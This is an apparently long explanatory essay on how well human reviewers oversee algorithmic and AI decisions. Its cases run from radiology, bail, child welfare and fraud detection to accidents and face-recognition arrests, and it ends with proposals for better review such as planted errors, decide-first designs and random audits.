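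Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists with someone who weighs evidence perfectly. They describe how a radiologist forms an opinion with an equation for the odds that a condition is present:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(odds from her own reading) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence).

A perfect reasoner gives both terms full weight (*b* = *d* = 1) and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists made two mistakes. They showed automation neglect, which here means they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion (*b* < *d*). They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this "signal dependence neglect".

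With automation neglect alone, the radiologists would have moved in the right direction but not far enough, so they would not have become worse. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can move them too far. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI's prediction partly reflects the same shadow. The prediction would triple her odds if it were independent evidence, but because she has already taken the shadow into account, it should raise them by only a fifth, to a chance of 44%. If she treats the prediction as independent, she arrives at 67%. Even if she gives it only half weight, she arrives at 54%, and may order treatment that she would otherwise rightly have withheld.

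This helps reconcile the study with trials in which doctors followed errors planted in an AI's advice. A radiologist can give the AI's advice too little weight in general and still follow it when it is wrong about a particular patient, so telling her to trust the AI more, or less, would fix only part of the problem.

Clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy modestly, bringing their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' opinion. A pale patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. The AI used only the X-ray, so it couldn't provide information about the cough.

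Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually divide cases between AI and radiologists. Software would check the AI's prediction and either accept it or send the patient to a radiologist, who in most cases wouldn't see the prediction. Many more patients would go to a radiologist who did see it if radiologists learned to combine it properly with their own judgment. This is almost the opposite of common practice, in which AI mostly advises a doctor who makes the decision.

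The recommendation applies only to this AI and these radiologists. The researchers used an academic system that read only images, and measured agreement with specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test. A hospital with a different system would have to repeat the measurement, and Green would require the same of any agency that combines people with software.

### Judges who override a risk score

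Bail decisions in one large city in the eastern United States provide evidence from real work. Judges there receive a score for each defendant, with a recommendation to release or detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether the judges' overrides improved on the recommendations. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* gives the period as October 2016 to March 2020. Under the law there, bail judges must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence, so it is unusually clear what counts as a good decision.

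A fair comparison is still difficult because a lenient judge releases more people, so more of them will get into trouble even if she predicts well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. But nobody knows what the people a judge detained would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from the cases of lenient judges, who release many people like those whom strict judges detain. They could compare judges' cases in this way because defendants came before judges more or less at random.

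On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had similar backgrounds, politics and experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

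Both groups of judges used the information in the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. Weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no measurable improvement in their results. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

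The estimates depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones, though several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. A tenth of the judges used their freedom to override well, so the estimates are strong evidence against giving every judge the same freedom, but not for taking it away from all of them. To keep only the helpful overrides, a court would have to measure each judge's results, since it could hardly identify the good judges from their CVs.

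Average accuracy also doesn't show who the errors harm. In June 2011, Kentucky introduced a policy that recommended against money bail for defendants whose predicted risk was low enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports Albright's finding that the racial gap in jailing grew afterwards, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black. Algorithms can have racial biases too, but here judges' overrides added to the gap.

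Evidence from parole is more favourable to human review. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers who could depart from an algorithm's recommended level of supervision, and found that parolees reoffended less when officers raised the level. This shows that the extra supervision worked for the people the officers chose, but not that officers chose better than an algorithm would have with the same number of extra places, because closer supervision might have reduced reoffending for many other parolees too.

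### Screeners who caught faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on welfare, health and criminal justice records. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the software marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker who wants to drop it needs a supervisor's approval.

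For more than a year, a fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by entering zero where a family had a record. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and could then see how workers had responded to errors that arose by accident.

The workers corrected for many scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families accepted more than half of those with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the displayed score made little difference to how likely workers were to investigate, even if it was more than 12 points too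 low.

The workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They did not investigate 43% of the families wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all families given that label. The county does not treat every correct label as calling for an investigation, and a worker may have good reason to drop a high-scoring case, for example because somebody has just investigated the family. If every correct label did call for an investigation, overrides like these would do more harm than good unless a large share of the labels were wrong.

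De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, and they had time to look up the family's records in the same database that the software's faulty figures came from. They had also learned the job before the software arrived, so it's unclear whether newer workers would do as well. The researchers looked back at ordinary work, so they couldn't test which of these reasons mattered most.

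The call workers also had a different task from the judges. A judge who overrides a risk score is usually trying to predict a person's behaviour better than the algorithm does. The call workers could notice that a score didn't fit the record in front of them without having to predict harm to children better than the software does when it works. People seem to be more useful for catching faulty inputs than for improving on a good forecast.

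### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MIDAS system allows a rough comparison of cases with and without human involvement. According to the final figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. The 93% error rate for the computer's unaided accusations, which the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) also gives, comes from an earlier, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

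In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but hadn't intended to commit fraud. A human reviewer can ask claimants about their intent, which a computer can't determine by comparing wage records.

If the two groups of cases were alike to begin with, the investigators cleared most of the wrong accusations. Out of every 100 accusations, 85 would have been wrong. If investigators had kept all 15 correct ones, they would have had to clear 73 of the wrong ones to bring the reversal rate down to 44%. But the agency may have sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence, in which case the investigators contributed less. The figures also cover only people who received a fraud penalty and didn't appeal, so they leave out everyone an investigator cleared beforehand.

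The investigators' failure to catch so many errors is clearer, because a reviewer who follows the same faulty rule as the computer will confirm its mistakes. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year.

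In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, as an investigator could have done at the start. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the averaging, which removed the most common error from every case, including those no investigator would have looked at.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

Agarwal's radiologists had an advantage because they could read the clinical history and the AI couldn't. Newer systems can ask for the history themselves. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turned into step-by-step consultations. The doctor or AI being tested decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle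 on a diagnosis, while a language model with access to the case file supplies the answers.

In October 2026, Microsoft published new results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, its diagnostic AI tool. The tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on the complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It diagnosed 83% of them correctly, while the physicians, who could consult reference material, diagnosed 36% correctly. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

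The physicians were generalists, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that hospitals would normally send such complex cases to specialists, who weren't part of the comparison. It adds that much of the system's improvement came from its underlying models, so it will probably improve as they do. The test was also a simulation that didn't measure patient outcomes, though a hospital study is planned, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports.

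Microsoft compared doctors with the AI but didn't have doctors review its diagnoses. On the complex cases, the AI is wrong 17% of the time, so to break even, a reviewing doctor would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. A generalist who finds the right answer in 36% of such cases is unlikely to manage that by diagnosing the patient again, but a specialist might.

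Doctors could still know things that the AI doesn't. In the simulation, every answer came from an accurate file, but real patients forget what they have taken or are too embarrassed to mention it, and laboratories mix up samples. A doctor who notices that a blood result can't belong to her patient has caught an error that a better diagnostician might miss. Workers in Allegheny County similarly noticed scores that didn't fit the family's record.

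## Whether making reviewers accountable improves their checking or shifts the blame

A doctor is more likely to notice a mixed-up blood sample if she is looking for one. An employer who wants reviewers to look harder could tell them that they will be held accountable for any mistakes they miss. That might make them more careful, or it might only determine in advance who will be blamed.

### Students, pilots and recruiters

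In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance on simulated flights and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than students who weren't held accountable. An office that holds caseworkers accountable for the number of claims they process shouldn't expect the same benefit, because the quickest way to process a claim is to agree with the software.

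Professional pilots responded differently. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

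Pilots may already feel so accountable for their passengers that an experimenter's instructions add little. If so, caseworkers and doctors, who also have careers to lose, probably resemble the pilots more than the students. The difference among the pilots doesn't prove that feeling accountable makes people careful, because conscientious people might both feel more accountable and check more. Even if feeling accountable does make people careful, an employer can't create that feeling just by adding a line to a job description.

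The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence they had expected but that was never there. Accountability requires people to explain what they did, so a reviewer could honestly tell an inquiry that she had looked at a payslip that never appeared on her screen. A record of what the screen showed would be more reliable than her memory.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that made recommendations. Some received only general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those warned about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly than those given only general information, but those told they were responsible did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Someone who already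 trusts the system can accept responsibility for its recommendation without looking at the evidence, whereas a warning about errors gives them a reason to look.

Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't necessarily help either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts in AI outputs without AI assistance were right 67.3% of the time with no accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus also didn't make people with AI assistance less likely to over-rely on it. The participants may already have been trying, in which case they needed better evidence more than a stronger incentive.

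### The rising price of attention

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, argue that motivating reviewers becomes more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the "human-AI contracting paradox". When errors are rare, a reviewer who is paid for accuracy earns almost as much by approving everything as by checking carefully.

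Suppose Anna's office can't see whether a caseworker really checks a flag, but later learns whether her decision was correct. It pays her a bonus *b* for each correct decision. With *e* again as the software's error rate, *c* as the share of errors that a check catches and *k* as the cost of a check, which here is her own effort, she gains by checking only if

*b* × *c* × *e* > *k*.

If a check costs her $1 of effort and, as before, catches half of the errors and a wrongful suspension does $2,000 of harm, the figures are:

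| Software's error rate | Harm an average check prevents | Bonus needed per correct decision | Office's cost per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $20 | $19 |
| 2% | $20 | $100 | $99 |
| 0.5% | $5 | $400 | $399 |

In every row, the check prevents more than $1 of harm, so somebody should make it. But the office must pay the bonus on nearly every flag, including all those the software got right. In every row after the first, these bonuses cost more than the harm the check prevents. In the last row, a caseworker who never looks at a file earns the bonus 99.5% of the time. Checking raises this to 99.75%, and the increase is worth just $1 to her.

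Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to keep people trying grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*. More complicated pay schemes may slow this growth, but no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it. The paper suggests planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the AI itself fails.

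Cachon also suggests making inspection quicker and easier, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. This helps, but even if each check in the example took half the effort, the office would still have to pay about $200 per flag at an error rate of 0.5%.

The argument assumes that people respond mainly to pay and know roughly how often the AI is wrong. The pilots who felt accountable seem to contradict the first assumption, and Skitka's students didn't meet the second, because they underestimated how reliable their aid was. Still, people do seem to save effort as the argument predicts. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction.

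The proof also assumes that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. In the example, a fine of just over $400 for each missed error would make checking worthwhile without bonuses, even at an error rate of 0.5%. But a caseworker who checked every flag would still miss half the errors, so she would pay the fine about once in every 400 flags despite doing her job. Few employers fine their staff, but many can discipline or dismiss them. An organisation that finds rewarding attention too expensive may therefore be tempted to punish occasional missed errors severely.

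De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) conclude from an economic model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems. Otherwise, operators pay for harm that their liability didn't help prevent.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, takes her term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that blaming the nearest operator can similarly protect a technological system, because people keep thinking the machine is sound and pay less attention to its designers and managers.

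One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system while trying to clear a blockage. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

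Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to "human error". The operators had made it much worse, but the plant's managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running, and its designers had built a control room that misled the operators. Those were also human errors, though people don't usually use the phrase to include them.

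Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, which made the plane stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. When the nose rose too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake by lowering the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

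The two younger pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes and had little practice flying without automation. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. French investigators described several of these problems, but American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

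Elish thinks aviation rules make this outcome more likely. US regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so investigators looking for a fault find only the pilot's. The standard doesn't measure whether pilots can take over in that time.

Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. Newspapers blamed a "computer mistake" for the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known they were giving overdoses, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests operators are most likely to be blamed unfairly when an accident becomes widely known before anyone has investigated it.

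She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Blame in a headline also matters less than a dismissal or a conviction. The crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, is a better test because investigators examined both the driver and the company in detail, and prosecutors had to decide whom to charge.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

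The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's developers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's test drivers regularly encountered them.

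The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the driver time to act. After that it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash completely, and by then it couldn't. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

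Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone. Investigators found that the phone had been streaming a video the whole time. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

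Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. About five months earlier, it had gone from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars but left each driver with more to do and nobody to keep them alert. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this driver's. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 other drivers breaking its rule against phones, so it knew that the rule alone didn't work. It had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

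The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's lack of oversight. The agency works to prevent accidents and does not assign blame, but readers can easily take a "probable cause" to be the guilty party. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* reports that the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the failures of both the driver and the software as "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture.

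Prosecutors charged only the driver. In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that she gave no further explanation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide but pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that putting her in the car alone meant a crash would happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

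Vasquez doesn't fit the idea of a moral crumple zone perfectly. She had a clear view of a lit road and could have braked, and staying off a phone doesn't take unusual concentration. Charging her is easier to defend than charging nobody at Uber for decisions that put the public at risk on every trip. It may have been hard to prove a crime by the company or any one manager, but the public can't judge that from the prosecutor's letter.

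Convicting Vasquez also did little to make test cars safer, and Uber's own changes did more. By the end of 2018 Uber had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted a driver who looked away. It had also left Volvo's emergency braking on and changed its software to account for people crossing in the middle of a road. In a simulation of the crash, Uber found that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the actual impact and avoided Herzberg, even if the driver never looked up.

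### Wrongful arrests from face recognition

The man in Green's Detroit example is Robert Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him at his home for stealing watches from a shop, because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to the thief. According to Green, the software's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. ClickOnDetroit's *'Shoddy investigative work'* (2020) reports that the chief, James Craig, apologised and said he was considering disciplining the investigators.

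Craig had grounds for his criticism. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed for Williams, the detective in charge had relied almost entirely on the match. Techdirt's *Detroit Police Chief Says Facial Recognition Software Involved In Bogus Arrest* points out that the printout carried a warning that it was "not a positive identification" and not enough for an arrest. But Craig had also said publicly that the software was wrong 96% of the time. That makes the detective's trust in it harder to excuse, but also raises the question of why the department gave detectives such a tool without requiring them to find other evidence first.

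Three years later, another wrongful arrest became public, and Craig's successor blamed mistakes in the investigation rather than the software, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). By the time Williams settled his case, people knew of at least three such arrests in the city. One detective's carelessness can explain a single case, but when different cases go wrong in the same way, the department should suspect its training and rules. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, blamed the technology and also faulted the police for treating a match as proof instead of a lead, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The settlement introduced rules that both sides described as among the best in the country.

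Individual reviewers still need to be accountable even when the rules are good. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. Osorio is suing the detective, alleging that department policy already treated a face match as only a lead and that the detective failed to verify it. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that police can't arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, for now, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from being sued personally.

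If Osorio's account is correct, the detective didn't follow the department's instructions, so it is reasonable to hold him accountable for the arrest. The ruling might also make other detectives more careful, because each now has a personal reason to look for a second piece of evidence.

### How the public divides blame

Ordinary people seem to blame operators even when the system around them is badly designed. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments in which a total of 780 people read about a patient who died after a hospital's AI triage system wrongly gave them low priority. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

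In the first experiment, the nurse either had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Her rating depended very strongly on whether she had any control, but hardly at all on whether she approved each decision or only monitored them. The ratings for the IT staff and the board followed a similar pattern, with smaller differences between having a human involved and having none. The AI's rating stayed about the same throughout.

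The second experiment also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. This affected how responsible people thought the IT staff and the board were, but made no significant difference to the nurse's rating. So bad design can increase the blame on managers without reducing the blame on the operator. The effect on managers was modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board.

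These are reactions to short written stories, and people who hear weeks of evidence may judge differently. The jury in the Tesla case, for example, assigned a third of the responsibility to the company. But the first experiment suggests that the public may hold someone whose job is to monitor many decisions at once about as responsible for a missed error as someone who examined and approved that particular case.

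### What a final human decision establishes

Organisations often defend the use of AI by saying that a human makes the final decision. The public can learn little from that assurance, as a 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab shows. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attributed the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

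Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

If a human did make the final decision, someone had the authority to refuse, but that doesn't establish how long they had, what they saw, or whether anything on the screen suggested that the intelligence was out of date. One person approving 1,000 targets in a day would have less than 90 seconds for each, while ten teams sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. Even 14 minutes might not help if every document in the file was equally old. People might also have chosen the same target from the same intelligence without the AI.

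### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

Some operators are negligent, and a person who ignores an obvious warning shouldn't escape blame because her employer also behaved badly. Someone could object that the idea of a moral crumple zone gives such people an excuse, but Elish doesn't deny that they can be at fault. Her term applies to people who had limited control, so we first have to find out how much control the operator had.

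A reviewer can fairly be blamed for missing an error only if she had enough time to check, information that could have revealed the error, and the authority to act on it. These conditions follow from the usual requirements of knowledge and control, and they have to hold in practice as well as on paper. A caseworker doesn't have the authority to reject the software's flag if her manager punishes her for it, and an hour with a file won't help her find an error if the file contains only the software's score.

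| Person | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at Three Mile Island | Hours | A misleading reading, and no sign of the closed valves | Could turn the pumps on or off |
| Pilots of Flight 447 | About four minutes | A stall warning that stopped and restarted confusingly | Could fly the plane, but two had little practice without automation |
| Safety driver in Tempe | Two to four seconds, if attentive | A clear view of a lit road | Could brake or steer |
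| Detective in Detroit | No emergency | A printout warning that the match was not an identification | Could look for other evidence |
| Anna's caseworker | Under a minute | A red label and a score | Could reject the flag |

The detective and the safety driver meet all three conditions, although the driver had very little time. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the right information, and Anna's caseworker lacked both information and time. The pilots are the hardest case, because they had been trained to fly and the remedy was simple, but the plane's warnings discouraged them from using it.

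The investigators in Tempe asked what an attentive driver could have done, but nobody stays perfectly attentive through a whole shift of watching a machine that rarely fails. A fairer standard is the attention a conscientious person could sustain in the same job. By that standard, a driver whose mind had wandered for a few seconds would deserve much less blame than one who was watching a video.

An employer can also test whether an error was one person's fault by giving the same case to several other reviewers, with the same screen and time limit, without telling them it is a test. If most of them catch the error, the first reviewer should have to explain why they missed it. If most of them would also have suspended Anna's payments, disciplining her caseworker won't protect the next claimant, and the manager who allowed a minute per claim is more to blame than the caseworker.

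## How oversight can be designed to work, and its limits with AI agents

Giving a caseworker ten minutes per claim instead of one does little good if she doesn't know what to look for or can't act on what she finds. An employer should first decide what the review is for. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* warns that adding a human makes people more willing to accept an AI system even if the human changes nothing. Researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to improve review, mostly for reviewers whose job is to catch errors.

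### Explanations

An explanation shows the reviewer why the system produced an output, for example by listing the factors that raised a score. It is meant to help her notice when the reasons are bad. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of automation bias, with 19,774 participants in total. It concluded that explanations can make people more comfortable with a system but often don't make decisions more accurate or reduce the bias.

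In one of these studies, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which highlight parts of the image. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Making explanations simpler or more detailed doesn't solve the problem. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with short, simple explanations. In another study that Romeo and Conti reviewed, complex explanations overloaded people.

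A wrong answer can have a plausible explanation. The screen for Anna's case could have shown the caseworker that the bakery's figure for March was twice what Anna had reported, which was true and would have made the flag more convincing. A note that the bakery had filed no wages for the month before would have helped more, because it points to something the caseworker can check in a few seconds. Such a note is easy to produce, but somebody has to know beforehand that late filing is a common cause of false flags, and once the developer knows that, they could also correct the rule.

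### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who must record their own answer before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it. Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that tested three designs meant to make people think for themselves. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. Others saw the answer immediately, with either an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. All the designs worked about equally well when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people using the first three designs followed it significantly less often. People also liked those three designs less, so an employer who lets staff choose the system they prefer may end up with one that helps them catch fewer errors.

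Deciding before seeing the AI's advice doesn't always improve accuracy. In a 2023 study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice first, although wrong advice also influenced them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed, or trusted the AI too much afterwards when it had agreed.

The main drawback is that the software saves a caseworker no time if she has to investigate every claim before she sees its score. An office could instead hide the score on one claim in 20 until she has answered, then show it, let her revise her answer, and compare the two answers. If she often abandons a correct answer after seeing a wrong score, the office has found automation bias that it could not detect from her overall rate of agreement with the scores.

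### Training on known failures

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's mistakes, and cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. This training is more specific than the general AI course that doctors took in the Pakistani trial, where they were still misled by planted errors.

Knowledge of the work itself also seems to help. In a 2024 study, 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds with an AI system, and those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The researchers didn't assign that training at random, so people with an aptitude for the work may have sought it out. Moderate knowledge of AI may even be harmful. In another study, people who had it relied too heavily on AI more often than people who knew very little or a lot about it.

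Training people on a system's failures can also make them trust it too little. When participants in a 2022 experiment saw a system's weaknesses before its strengths, they made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A caseworker who spends a day looking at wrong flags might start to reject correct ones, so the examples should include cases where the software was right for reasons that weren't obvious. The examples also go out of date, because software updates may remove old mistakes and introduce new ones.

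### Planting errors

Security staff who screen luggage by X-ray may go a long time without seeing a weapon. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS suggests a similar method for people who oversee automated decisions.

Planted errors give reviewers a reason to keep looking and let them see how well they are doing, which Anna's caseworker otherwise hardly ever learns. The employer also learns what share of errors the reviewers catch, which it can't work out from real errors because nobody knows how many of those the reviewers missed.

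Reviewing each planted case takes time that could go to a real one, and somebody has to make sure that the false decision never takes effect. The results also depend on which errors are planted. An office that plants only claims with obviously impossible wages won't learn whether its caseworkers can spot subtler errors.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If software can identify which of its answers are uncertain, people can spend their time checking those. Suppose it flags 1,000 claims and 20 of the flags are wrong. It marks 100 flags as uncertain, including 12 of the wrong ones. A team with 1,000 minutes could spend one minute on every flag or ten minutes on each uncertain flag. If a one-minute check catches 10% of errors and a ten-minute check catches 80%, the team would catch 2 errors by checking every flag and about 10 by checking only the uncertain ones. The radiology study's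 recommendation to divide cases between AI and doctors relied on a similar idea.

In this example, however, nobody reviews the 8 errors the software made with high confidence. A system often can't detect that a situation is beyond its capabilities. EDPS gives the example of a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, and so couldn't warn the driver. Anna's claim had a high fraud score, so an office that sent only middling scores to caseworkers would have suspended her payments without anyone opening her file. Before relying on this approach, a deployer needs to check how many of the known errors the system marked as uncertain.

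### Reviewing a random sample

An office can find confident errors by having a second person examine a random sample of all decisions. The sample doesn't need to be large to reveal a common fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, a sample of *n* will include at least one affected decision with a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A sample of 300 claims has a 95% chance of including at least one affected by a fault that occurs in one claim in 100, but only a 26% chance if the fault occurs in one in 1,000. The second reviewer must then recognise the fault, so she should work from the original documents without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The EDPS calls two independent judgements a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second person checks the first one's decision, so the first judgement is more likely to influence the second.

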